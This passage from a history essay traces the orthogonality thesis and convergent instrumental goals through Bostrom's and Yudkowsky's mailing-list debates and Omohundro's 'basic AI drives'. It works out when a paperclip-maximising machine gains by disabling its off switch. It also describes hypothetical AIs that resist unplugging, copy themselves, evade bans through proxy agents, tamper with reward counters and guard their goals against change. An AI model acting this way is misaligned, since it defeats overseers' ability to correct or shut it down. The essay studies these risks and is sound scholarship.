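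These people had a good deal of influence, but many of their colleagues came from outside the Extropian circle. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) brought existential risk to a wide readership, was a moral philosopher known for work on the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes. Vincent Müller, another philosopher, ran much of the institute's conference programme on AI. Allan Dafoe, who joined in 2017, built up the AI governance team. Bostrom's CV also lists referees from outside the circle, including the astronomer Martin Rees, the ethicists Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan, and several philosophers of science.

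### Which came first?

If Bostrom was essentially an academic who found useful material on a mailing list, we would expect his subjects to have come from his philosophical training, with transhumanist themes added later. We would also expect him to have cited transhumanists much as an anthropologist cites informants, and most of his colleagues to have had no connection with the movement. If he was essentially a transhumanist who obtained an academic post, we would expect his subjects to have been much the same before and after he obtained it. We would also expect him to have treated the movement's writers as predecessors and brought some of his old associates with him.

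Bostrom's subjects fit the transhumanist reading best. By 2002, when he was still a junior lecturer, he had written about superintelligence, enhancement and the survival of humanity, and these subjects occupied him for the next two decades at Oxford, although he changed where he published and how he argued. The main exception is the Doomsday Argument, which he took from academic philosophy and physics and had a professional reason to pursue, though it also suited his existing preoccupation with the future.

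His citations are harder to interpret. In the 2012 article he acknowledged Yudkowsky and Omohundro, as a scholar does with predecessors. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* he credited I. J. Good with the first clear statement that self-improving machines could bring sudden change, but he praised the email discussions without citing a single message. An outsider might have left out those citations, but so might a participant who had learned what journals expect. The omission is better evidence of academic convention than of his loyalties, and it made contributions to the email list easy to lose.

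Bostrom brought old associates to Oxford, most notably Sandberg, but they were a minority of the institute's staff. Outside panels and university rules limited whom he could appoint. Sandberg complains that it was almost impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, so the staff list may reflect Oxford's rules more than Bostrom's preferences.

He also changed how he described himself. No journal article on his CV after 2006 has the word "transhumanist" in its title. The CV still lists the association under professional service, next to his work as a referee, but as "WTA / H+", an organisation for studying issues raised by "present and emerging technologies". His views may have shifted, or he may have wanted to keep a label from distracting readers. The same CV spells out the word in dozens of entries from the earlier period, so he wasn't hiding much.

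Khatchadourian judged that Bostrom had become arguably the leading transhumanist philosopher by bringing order to ideas that might never have survived outside a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem". On this view, Bostrom was a transhumanist who brought the discipline of analytic philosophy to the movement. The dates roughly fit this view, though it understates how early his academic and transhumanist lives overlapped. He was in academic training before he joined the list, and still in training when he set out to make transhumanism academic. He never had to choose between an established philosophical career and the movement, because he began both as a student.

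In a 2018 poem that Sandberg reprints, Bostrom jokingly pictured the institute as a tweedy don by day and a superhero by night, and asked why it should not be at Oxford, where "our spandex costumes blend in with the scholarly gowns". He spoke more seriously to Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, about the purpose of academic method, saying that one aim of *Superintelligence* had been to break the problem of control into smaller pieces that people could research. He added that he had written it with no particular audience in mind except an earlier version of himself. That earlier self had been a student on the Extropians' list, so the book that academics read as philosophy had a transhumanist as its imagined reader.

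## Where did the orthogonality thesis come from?

The idea that intelligence does not determine what a being wants is much older than the Extropians' list. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In his view, we can use reason to discover facts and work out how to achieve an end, but the end itself has to come from a desire. He even wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. If he was right, a being could reason flawlessly and want almost anything.

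Immanuel Kant took the opposite view. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that reason itself gives every rational being, whatever it wants, a moral law to act only on principles it could will everyone to follow. A man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will break fails this test, because if everybody did so, nobody would believe such promises. Kant thought that reason could move the man to be honest without any desire. Alan Gewirth defended a modern relative of this view in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being in order to act, so it must claim them for itself and, to be consistent, respect them in others. Armstrong notes that A. Kornai used Gewirth's argument as a starting point for the morality of AI. On this view, a machine that reasoned well enough would behave decently.

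Kant did not think that cleverness makes people good. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he remarked that even a nation of devils could organise a state, so long as they were intelligent. When he disagreed with Hume about reason, he meant more by "reason" than skill at getting what one wants, so a follower of Kant can accept that a brilliant planner may be wicked. Hume was writing about human motives. Neither of them asked which goals could go with which level of ability, or considered minds far more capable than ours.

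### The exchange of December 1998

Two members of the Extropians' list argued over that question in December 1998. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen, wanted people to create a superintelligence as soon as they could. He reasoned that nobody knew what was objectively right but a superintelligence could find out, so creating one was the best thing anyone could do. Nick Bostrom, a twenty-five-year-old doctoral student, thought this left too much to chance. In a post of 22 November, Bostrom (1998) had written that a "singleton", his name for a future world that acts as one on global matters, could adopt any of a large number of goals. He thought that human choices made before superintelligence arrived might decide which future came about.

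On 4 December Bostrom attacked the premise that nobody knows what is right. He pointed out that everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people know a few moral truths like that, he argued, they may also know that those now alive ought to get the chance to survive. He thought it would be right to postpone superintelligence by a year if doing so would greatly improve everybody's chances.

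Yudkowsky replied three hours later. He would not claim to know that torture was wrong, only that there was at least a 90 per cent probability that it was not right, though he would "cheerfully shoot such a torturer". He saw no need to plan for human survival, because the moral reasoning for it would bind superintelligent beings too, unless that reasoning was mistaken. He acknowledged that if morality did not bind such beings at all, people would have "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying it.

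Hal Finney (1998) joined in the same day and suggested defining a moral system as any way of ranking possible actions from best to worst, including rankings that people would normally call immoral. A computer program could produce such a ranking, and there are infinitely many possible programs, so there might be infinitely many moral systems too. He asked what could single out one of them as absolute. Yudkowsky answered that he defined moral systems in almost exactly the same way. He said he did not know whether an objective one existed, but he hoped so, and thought it would take a superintelligence to settle the question.

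Bostrom then turned to the possibility Yudkowsky had described as a real problem. In a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in his reply of 6 December, Bostrom said he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He noted that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise good and bad, but thought that whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on how altruistic it was. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences and link them to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

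Bostrom was applying Hume's separation of belief from motive to machines. He expressed only a doubt about whether a superintelligence could be bad, and had not yet arrived at the later thesis that it could have more or less any goal.

Yudkowsky called the proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if people built in the wrong values, or two values that conflicted, and suggested that the machine might remove the source of the conflict. He also challenged Bostrom to define "human". Under a rigid definition, a machine devoted to human survival might keep people alive for ever, forbid them to upload their minds into computers or even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. He argued that any error in the starting values would either cancel out or grow as the machine developed, and he had no idea where a growing error would end. He wanted a machine that seeks correct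 answers. He gave built-in constraints about a 1 per cent chance of leading to paradise where the alternative was extermination. He wrote that making sure the machines were kind to humans would be immoral, as bad as torturing children to death.

Several of Yudkowsky's objections have held up. Like Wiener and Minsky before him, he saw that a powerful machine could follow a badly written goal to a horrible result. But his remedy depended on the machine caring about the correct answer once it found it, and Bostrom had just given him a reason to doubt that it would.

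The next day Bostrom explained his plan in more detail. He argued that a superintelligence would be able to work out what people mean by words like "good" and "right", so its designers would have to define a moral system that values human survival and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. If they got it wrong, he admitted, humanity might be finished. He suggested a clause allowing humans or their descendants to overrule the other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the coming change to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom proposed climbing into the driver's seat as early as possible. He would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive". On 11 December Bostrom told another subscriber that he was not claiming that objective moral truths exist. His case against Yudkowsky works whether or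 not they do, since a machine might be indifferent to them.

### The "Posthuman mind control" thread

The argument resumed in February 1999 over a sentence in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom was revising. The sentence said that designers could make tolerance and respect for human well-being core elements of a new mind's programming. Yudkowsky wanted to add that some people thought this "a hideous mistake", and guessed that the roboticist Hans Moravec might agree with him. Bostrom replied on 21 February that Moravec had written the opposite in his latest book, *Robot*. Moravec held that every nuance of a robot's motivation is a design choice, and that engineers could make robots enjoy serving people.

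Bostrom argued that a being with a fundamental value does not, by definition, want to change it, so a machine would not try to escape its fundamental values. He added that few people try to abolish their survival instinct when they learn that evolution gave it to them. Yudkowsky quoted this on 23 February and answered that he was trying to abolish his, because an instinct produced for evolutionary reasons was unlikely to match what was right. "Your posthumans will find their own goals", he wrote, whatever goals they started with, and he said he had a formal result to prove it.

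Bostrom responded with "What?!?" and proposed a compromise. Designers could give the machines respect for human rights as a default and let them think freely. If there was an objective morality, the machines would discover it and change their values. This proposal was hard to reconcile with his view that no being wants to change its fundamental values. If he was right about that, freedom to revise the default would make no difference, as Yudkowsky had already pointed out.

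Yudkowsky set out his result on 24 February. Imagine a machine that begins with no goals. Either some goal has real value, with an unknown probability *p*, or no goal has any, with probability 1 − *p*. If nothing has value, all choices are equally good, so that possibility cannot favour one action over another. In ordinary notation, the difference in expected value between two actions A and B is

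*p* × [V(A) − V(B)] + (1 − *p*) × 0,

where V is the value of each action if something does matter. As long as *p* is above zero, its size has no effect on which action comes out ahead, and the machine can act as if something matters. Yudkowsky expected general knowledge to fill in the rest. A machine that has learned that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it would, for example, set itself the goal of thinking about what has value. A machine that began with the goal of making humans happy would also work out goals of its own, and these could conflict with the original one.

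On 25 February Bostrom raised two objections to this. He argued that a machine that knew nothing about objective values would have no reason to look for them, since for all it knew the search might have horribly negative value. He also denied that a rational agent must care about V at all. He held that an agent is rational if she chooses the actions that maximise her expected utility, as determined by her present preferences. On this view, someone who has considered the long-term consequences and still wants above all to play the computer game *Duke Nukem* is not irrational to play it.

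Bostrom's point about preferences is central to the dispute. Yudkowsky's calculation gives a machine a reason to act only if it already wants whatever has objective value, and the two men disagreed about whether a machine that wanted something else could be highly intelligent. Bostrom had stated his own position the evening before, in a reply to another subscriber, Billy Brown: "Understanding is not enough; the will must also be there".

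Brown worried that a machine might interpret its values in ways its designers didn't intend. If it held that harming humans is wrong, and that force is permissible to prevent murder, it might extend the first rule to animals and blow up a McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom thought that designers could easily avoid this by giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as its creators intended. Brown also expected such a machine to improve its own goal system eventually, and Bostrom asked, "Improve according to what standard?" Brown (1999) replied that it would use the standards people use when their values conflict or don't fit a new situation. It would not turn psychotic one morning, but would gradually reach views that humans might share if they had the same intelligence and experience.

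Bostrom's question is hard to answer from either Yudkowsky's position or Brown's. An agent can judge a proposed change to its goals only by the goals it already has, and by that standard most changes to its deepest goals will look like losses. On 28 February Bostrom added that people alter their lesser values in light of more fundamental ones, and that deciding how best to serve a value in a new situation does not change the value. He allowed that fundamental values may change in other ways. The next day he pointed out that people's values shift at puberty without anyone choosing it.

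Yudkowsky also questioned whether a superintelligence would have goals in this sense. On 25 February he praised Bostrom's imagined machines as "reasonably alien" but thought they were not alien enough. He argued that goal systems were an accident of how human minds work. A machine's choices would follow from its knowledge and methods of reasoning, so they would change, even if only slightly, as it became more intelligent. Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so a system that behaves intelligently has goals by definition. Such a system needs no emotions, and he gave the example of a shrewd military commander who wants to defeat the enemy but feels nothing about it.

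Yudkowsky objected that people switch fundamental values whenever they change religion. He wrote that his own had gone from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about superintelligence, and finally to doing what is right. Bostrom thought that people are often not driven by the values they profess, and that "do what is right" was almost empty as a goal.

On 3 March Bostrom tried to make the idea of a fundamental value precise by describing a simple robot, RatioBot, that lives on a computer screen. One part is a list that gives a number to each possible state of its world. Another part simulates every sequence of actions ten moves ahead and chooses the one that leads to the highest number. A cleverer version, RatioBotII, has a third part that looks further ahead and sets intermediate goals. The list contains the robot's fundamental values, and the intermediate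 goals are only means to achieving them.

Someone could replace RatioBot's list without changing its planning, or improve its planning without changing the list, so the design illustrates the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom did not draw this conclusion, since he was only explaining a term. Yudkowsky replied that human minds do not work that way, because people hold their purposes much as they hold other beliefs and drop them when the justification fails. He asked whether Bostrom thought his own fundamental values were true. Bostrom said he did not understand the question. He agreed that RatioBot was not a model of the human mind, and considered it an open question whether machines would keep the values people gave them.

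The two men also disagreed about what was at stake. Bostrom feared that evolution among AIs might favour selfish ones that would annihilate humans and take their resources. On 2 March Yudkowsky said he would oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, but was "content to let transhumans make their own judgements". On 25 March, three weeks after the thread's last exchanges, Yudkowsky was still urging people to create a powerful AI as fast as possible.

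Bostrom used the independence of intelligence and goals mainly to reassure people. If designers can choose a machine's goals, they can choose good ones, and he thought that with enough care they could probably avoid a disaster. He and others later used the same idea as a warning, after they came to think that choosing good goals would be very difficult.

### Yudkowsky changes sides

Over the next few years, Yudkowsky gave up his belief that intelligence leads to morality. In later autobiographical posts, he wrote that the change was complete only around 2003, some two years after *Creating Friendly AI*. If so, the Singularity Institute was about three years old when its founder fully accepted the view that Bostrom had put to him in 1998. People often make the history of their opinions neater than it was, but his writing from the time supports his account.

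*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Yudkowsky, describes an AI that learns from the problem of making humans smile and might end up with a goal it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In 1999 Yudkowsky had expected a machine to notice that such a goal was poor and replace it, but the machine in the 2004 paper keeps the goal and becomes better at pursuing it.

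Yudkowsky gave the reasons more fully in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. Bostrom also commented on the draft, which began by explaining why humans resemble one another (Yudkowsky 2006). Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection cannot build the adaptation unless nearly everyone already carries most of the genes. Complex mental machinery must therefore be almost universal in a species that reproduces sexually. People can predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, but they mistakenly try this on things that are not human.

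He then asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny circle inside a slightly larger one that contains all living things, and the rest of the huge map is open to AI. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He argued that nobody can therefore infer what a machine will want just from knowing that it is intelligent.

In one passage, Yudkowsky reverses what he had written in 1999. Old science-fiction magazines often showed a monstrous insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky imagines an illustrator who, when challenged, concedes that the insect might start out preferring hard shells, but supposes that it would discover that soft skin is nicer and re-engineer its own tastes. Yudkowsky replies that an alien that likes hard shells would not want to make that change. Bostrom had said the same about fundamental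 values in February 1999, and Yudkowsky had told him flatly that he was wrong.

Yudkowsky's argument that possible minds vary widely removes one common reason for expecting machines to be like us, but it does not prove the orthogonality thesis. Calculators of very different designs agree on sums, and a follower of Kant could say that very different minds would likewise agree on morality if they reasoned well enough. Ruling out that possibility requires a claim about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

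### Bostrom's definition and Armstrong's defence

Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He opened with the space of possible minds and quoted Yudkowsky's passage on whether a giant insect would find human women attractive. Bostrom wrote that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to us to have very different personalities, but are close together in that wider space. A machine need not care about food, injury or its reputation, and its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

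Bostrom's thesis is that "more or less" any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with "more or less" any final goal. It is a claim only about what is logically possible, and it allows a few exceptions. In a footnote, he adds that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may not be easy in practice, even for people who know how to make it intelligent. He also noted that an agent may not really have a goal unless the goal is built into the way it makes decisions, which could itself require some intelligence.

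Bostrom used Hume to block an objection. Someone might say that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs necessarily motivate. If Hume was right, beliefs never motivate by themselves, and the objection fails. But Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume, and gave three ways in which it could hold even if Hume was wrong:

- an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motives that its beliefs produced;
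- great intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs at all;
- someone might build a powerful system so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

In 1998 Bostrom was ready to grant that a superintelligence would recognise good and bad. By 2012 his case was stronger, and he no longer needed to grant this. His argument also depends heavily on his narrow definition of intelligence. A Kantian who agrees that devils can plan would have little to object to except his use of the word "intelligence".

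Stuart Armstrong defended the thesis the next year in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics*, describing it as similar to Hume's view but narrower. He said some readers might find it too obvious to need defending, but he defended it because the claim that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally was "surprisingly common". Like Bostrom in 1998, he pointed to clever people with very different morals, including the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and the murderer Ted Kaczynski. These examples suggest that intelligence and goodness vary separately among humans, but they cover a narrow range of intelligence, so they provide little evidence about superintelligence.

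Armstrong began by admitting that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Like Bostrom, he made an exception for goals such as wanting to be less intelligent. He also excluded goals that would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to look up. He then defended the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

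His main argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI maximises whatever reward signal it receives, and no other agent does better by more than a fixed amount. This holds whatever the reward is for, so AIXI could be paired with any measurable goal. No real computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagined a similar agent with unlimited resources that tries to design a practical AI that shares its goal. If it could succeed, then an AI with that goal can exist in our world.

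Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that, for some goal G, even the ideal designer would fail to build an efficient agent with that goal. They must also hold that a human society would fail after a million years of work with vast resources, and that neither training nor evolution could ever produce such an agent. Armstrong found these claims extraordinarily strong. The argument puts pressure on opponents but doesn't quite refute them, because it only shows what they must accept if they deny the thesis. Armstrong also set aside the philosophical dispute over whether moral facts exist, because he thought nobody could currently settle it by evidence.

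Armstrong was more cautious about machines that people might actually build. The thesis is trivially true of an AI like RatioBot, whose utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, is a separate and replaceable part. But neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no such part, so he looked for arguments that would cover them too. Yudkowsky had raised this difficulty in 1999, when he denied that superintelligences would have goals as separate components. Armstrong reasoned that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can probably give it any goal that some human has had, and human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. He admitted that this did not prove the thesis for buildable machines, and claimed only that high intelligence constrains their goals very little. He thought designers should mainly take the thesis as a warning that intelligence alone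 would not guarantee good behaviour.

### Who originated it?

The answer depends on which of the five senses of "originated" is meant. No one has a secure claim to the first mention. Good and Wiener had hinted at the idea decades earlier, and Finney counted the possible moral systems two days before Yudkowsky answered Bostrom's doubts about superintelligence and morality. Moravec's remark that motivation is a design choice appeared in a book published by February 1999, so he had probably written it before the December exchange. But Finney did not connect his moral systems with levels of intelligence, and Moravec was discussing how to make robots into good servants.

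Bostrom has the best claim to have first argued for the thesis about superintelligence in particular. In December 1998 he gave reasons for thinking that intelligence does not bring moral motivation, and by the following March he had defended them against several objections. His reasons were largely Hume's. Bostrom also gave the idea its name and its first careful general statement in 2012, nine years after illustrating an extreme case of it with his paperclip example. Yudkowsky contributed the picture of a vast space of minds with which the 2012 article opens. Armstrong narrowed the claim and added the arguments from ideal agents. These texts do not show who persuaded the wider world.

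Bostrom argued for the idea behind the orthogonality thesis on a transhumanist mailing list in 1998 and 1999, years before he had a post at Oxford. He was studying for a doctorate in philosophy and reasoned like a philosopher. His main opponent was Yudkowsky, who later founded the Singularity Institute. The posts therefore don't fit either of two simple accounts, that an Oxford philosopher originated the thesis or that he gave academic respectability to an idea from the Singularity Institute's circle. Yudkowsky later changed his mind, but no evidence shows that Bostrom's posts were the cause.

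An earlier post could overturn part of this account. If someone on the list had argued before December 1998 that a superintelligence might have any goal, Bostrom would not have been the first to make the argument. If he had also read that post, the case that the idea emerged collectively on the list would be much stronger. The most likely place to find such a post is the list's private early years. A paper or a set of seminar notes from the London School of Economics that applied Hume to machines would instead support an origin in academic philosophy. In either case, Bostrom would still have named the thesis, and he would lose credit for the definition only if someone had published a general statement with similar conditions before 2012.

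## Where did the idea of convergent instrumental goals come from?

The orthogonality thesis holds that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. The idea of convergent instrumental goals still lets us predict some of its behaviour, because certain means, such as staying switched on, are useful whatever the goal is.

### The switch-off calculation

Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips a day, has ten days to work, and cares only about the expected number of paperclips. There is a chance *p* that its operators will switch it off for good after day 1. If it ignores the risk, it makes 100 paperclips on the first day and has a 1 − *p* chance of making 900 more, so it can expect

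100 + (1 − *p*) × 900.

Alternatively, it can spend day 1 disabling the switch, making nothing that day and 900 paperclips over the next nine. This gives up 100 paperclips for certain to avoid losing 900 with probability *p*, so it produces more on average when 900*p* > 100, or when *p* is above 1/9 (about 11 per cent).

The result would be the same if the machine produced decimals of pi or meals for the hungry, since the units cancel out. The machine would also resist being switched off even without a fear of death. Unlike Good's "selfish" machine of 1962, it places no value on itself.

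The threshold depends on the machine's circumstances. With a hundred days of work ahead, it falls to 1 in 99, and with only two days the machine never gains by resisting. If disabling the switch works only half the time, *p* has to exceed 2/9. If the operators would immediately install another machine that makes paperclips just as well, switching off the first one would not reduce the number of paperclips, so it has no reason to resist. A machine whose only goal is to make 100 paperclips has finished by the end of day 1, though it might still try to stay on to recheck the count, like Bostrom's machine with its 32. Resisting may also be a poor way to lower the risk, since the machine may do better by working well if that makes the operators less likely to use the switch.

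### Subgoals in *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky was using the distinction between ends and means on the Extropians' mailing list by 6 September 2000. Jason Joel Thompson had asked whether a superior intelligence would find a way around anything that limited it. Yudkowsky replied that Thompson was confusing supergoals (what Bostrom later called final goals) with subgoals, which are means. He wrote that designers could tell a sufficiently intelligent AI what to do, but not how to do it.

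That month he set aside a longer paper to write a small one on friendly AI. He announced in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), posted to the list on 18 April, that the friendly AI paper had taken eight months and was now twice as long as the rest of the original paper. The Singularity Institute formally released it on 15 June as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), at more than 270 pages.

In it, Yudkowsky explained how a subgoal gets its value. If an event has a desirability of 14.81, and another event has an 83 per cent chance of leading to it, the second event has a desirability of 12.29, other things being equal. This value comes entirely from the first event, and disappears if the machine learns that the second event doesn't lead to the first after all. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue counted pieces to judge its position, but pieces are valuable only as a means to the supergoal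 of winning.

He also noticed that some rules of thumb apply to almost all plans, whatever their purpose. His example was a traveller who always leaves for the airport half an hour early. If she arrives early, she loses half an hour, but if she arrives half an hour late, she loses the price of the ticket, perhaps a whole day, and whatever she was travelling to do. Yudkowsky called leaving a margin for error a "generalized subgoal". The traveller reasons much like the paperclip machine, since she accepts a small, certain loss to avoid a large, possible one. But Yudkowsky was describing human prudence, and did not use the example to explain why a machine would try to survive or gather resources.

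Elsewhere in the document, Yudkowsky mentioned an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and turns the whole Solar System into computers, exterminating humanity along the way. This is a clear case of a harmless goal leading to a dangerous demand for resources. Yudkowsky raised it as a sceptic's possible objection to a one-paragraph definition of friendliness. He answered that the story alarms us because we all recognise the outcome as unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood the judgement behind our reaction might avoid it.

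Yudkowsky's example of a machine that seeks resources probably wasn't his own. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) cite a standard AI textbook and credit Minsky with a version in which the machine consumes the Earth. By 2001 Yudkowsky had both this example and a general concept of means that serve many plans, but in these passages he did not combine them into the claim that machines with very different goals would seek the same things.

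### Omohundro's drives

Stephen Omohundro made that claim in a talk in San Francisco on 9 September 2007. He was a computer scientist with a doctorate in physics, and his company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build a self-improving AI. He began the talk, which he published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), by arguing that self-improvement would make very different machines alike, whether they started as neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

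Omohundro started from the economic theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded in the 1940s. They began with axioms that a rational agent should obey. Such an agent has a utility function, which scores outcomes, and a set of probabilities, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score. Omohundro thought it would be hard to show that a machine with a complicated history must obey any particular axioms, so he argued instead that breaking them leaves a machine worse off.

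Omohundro gave the example of someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. He will drive in circles, using up time and fuel, and never be better off by his own standards. Omohundro also recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution removes such weaknesses only if they matter often enough in a species' environment. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and Omohundro expected it to remove as many as it could.

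Anything such a machine does will take space, time, matter and usable energy, and having more of these helps with nearly any goal. Omohundro therefore predicted that four subgoals would arise "for almost any underlying fundamental goal", whether the machine was seeking money, peace or happiness, playing chess or proving theorems. He called them drives, by analogy with human ones. A machine could have a goal that overrides them, but this would have an economic cost.

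His favourite example was a chess machine whose programmer finds it trying to protect itself, and then to build a spaceship, because most of the available resources are in space. He didn't think all the results would be bad. The drive towards creativity might produce music and even love. A weak system might also protect itself by scrambling its energy supply so that no other system could use it, and a stronger system would then do better to trade with it than to conquer it.

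Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) on his website that November and revised it the following January. The published paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is not limited to one kind of task. It lists more drives than the 2007 version. He described these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The table compares both lists with Bostrom's.

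| Means | Omohundro, 2007 talk | Omohundro, 2008 paper | Bostrom, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | self-preservation | self-protection | self-preservation |
| Keeping the same goals | part of self-preservation | protecting the utility function | goal-content integrity |
| Better reasoning | assumed of any rational system | self-improvement and rationality | cognitive enhancement |
| Doing more with less | efficiency | efficient use of resources | technological perfection |
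| More resources | acquisition | acquisition | acquisition |
| New ways to reach goals | creativity | not listed | not listed |

On 3 March 2008, at a workshop after the conference in Memphis, he had ten minutes to persuade AI researchers. He told them, according to *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being unplugged, break into other computers to copy itself and behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. He doubted that designers could solve this by forbidding self-improvement. If they gave the robot a revulsion against altering its own code, for instance, it might build another agent to do the forbidden work. He also warned against telling the robot to maximise a number in its memory that counts its wins, because it could increase the number without playing.

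His audience did not take such dangers for granted. In *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), Omohundro recalled that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had asked the roughly 130 scientists in Memphis whether they would press ahead with general AI even if it were highly likely to cause human extinction. About half raised their hands. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood why a chess robot would avoid being turned off, while adults at his early lectures had stood up, red-faced, and shouted at him.

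Omohundro used economics to make his case to computer scientists, at Memphis and, according to *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), at Stanford the previous October. He was not an academic philosopher or known for arguing on mailing lists, but he had ties to the Singularity Institute. The San Francisco meeting was the institute's annual conference, as Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, and by 1 October 2007 Omohundro sat on its advisory board. In his talk he repeated Good's lines about the last invention, which Yudkowsky had quoted at the same event, and like many others he left out the proviso about docility. Two weeks after Memphis he spoke to the World Transhumanist Association.

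Given these connections, he may have picked up the conclusion from the institute's circle and supplied the economic reasoning himself. The talks offer little evidence either way. In Memphis he thanked Carl Shulman, later a researcher at the institute, but the thanks were for additions to an argument he himself had already made.

### Did he prove too much?

Omohundro applied his claim to AI systems "of any design", and told the Memphis conference that this included every system its speakers had discussed. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objected that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space of chess positions it searches. Such a program cannot prefer staying on to being switched off, because neither is a chess position. The objection is sound for ordinary chess programs, and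 Omohundro had partly anticipated it. He said that a system needs at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions for his claim to apply, which is hard to reconcile with his including every system discussed at the conference.

Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined Omohundro's paper in *AI prediction case study 5*, written for the proceedings of a 2012 conference. They distinguished the weak claim that an AI could develop these drives from the strong claim that it very likely would. They thought Omohundro had given strong evidence for the weak claim, since each step makes the machine better at achieving its original goal.

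The strong claim needed more assumptions. An agent whose preferences do not yet fit a utility function might decide that adopting one is dangerous, because a perfect maximiser sacrifices anything its function leaves out. An agent that could be exploited in theory may also not be exploited much in practice. People waste money on extended warranties, but they seldom lose it repeatedly in the same blatant way.

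Armstrong and his colleagues also tested Omohundro's model against human behaviour. Many people don't try to become more rational, and some reject powerful careers. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit make a person fitter to serve Satan. One reader replied that a person who gives up some rationality for pleasure is trading a means for an end, as the theory predicts. That explains the people who choose pleasure, but not Cotton, who thought the means itself was harmful. Armstrong and his colleagues still considered the model useful, in the way that supply and demand curves are useful although real shoppers don't follow them exactly.

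### From drives to instrumental goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom credited Omohundro and reached much the same list of instrumental goals with a shorter argument. Omohundro had tried to show that machines of all kinds would become rational planners. Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly, so the superintelligent agents in his argument were rational planners from the start. He therefore did not need the weakest part of Omohundro's case, but his thesis could not establish whether real AI systems would be agents of that kind.

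Bostrom openly doubted the part he left out, which concerned consistent beliefs. The usual argument for consistency is that a clever bookmaker can offer an inconsistent person a set of bets that each look good to her but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom pointed out that someone who never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or who refuses to bet, has little to fear from inconsistency and may save some mental effort. He gave the example of the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

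Bostrom's thesis is that some means raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro had already made the point about goals, but the reference to situations is more distinctive. Omohundro said the drives will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, which suggests that they are missing only when a designer has worked to prevent them or chosen an unusual goal. Bostrom allowed that circumstances alone could remove an agent's reason to pursue these means. For example, a paperclip machine has no reason to resist being switched off if its operators have an equally good replacement ready, even though nobody designed it to accept being switched off.

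He also ranked the goals differently from what human experience would suggest, arguing that for software that can copy itself, keeping the same final goals matters more than survival. If the operators left the paperclip machine running but changed its goal to making staples, it would lose 900 future paperclips, the same as if they had switched it off. It would lose none if they destroyed it and a copy carried on.

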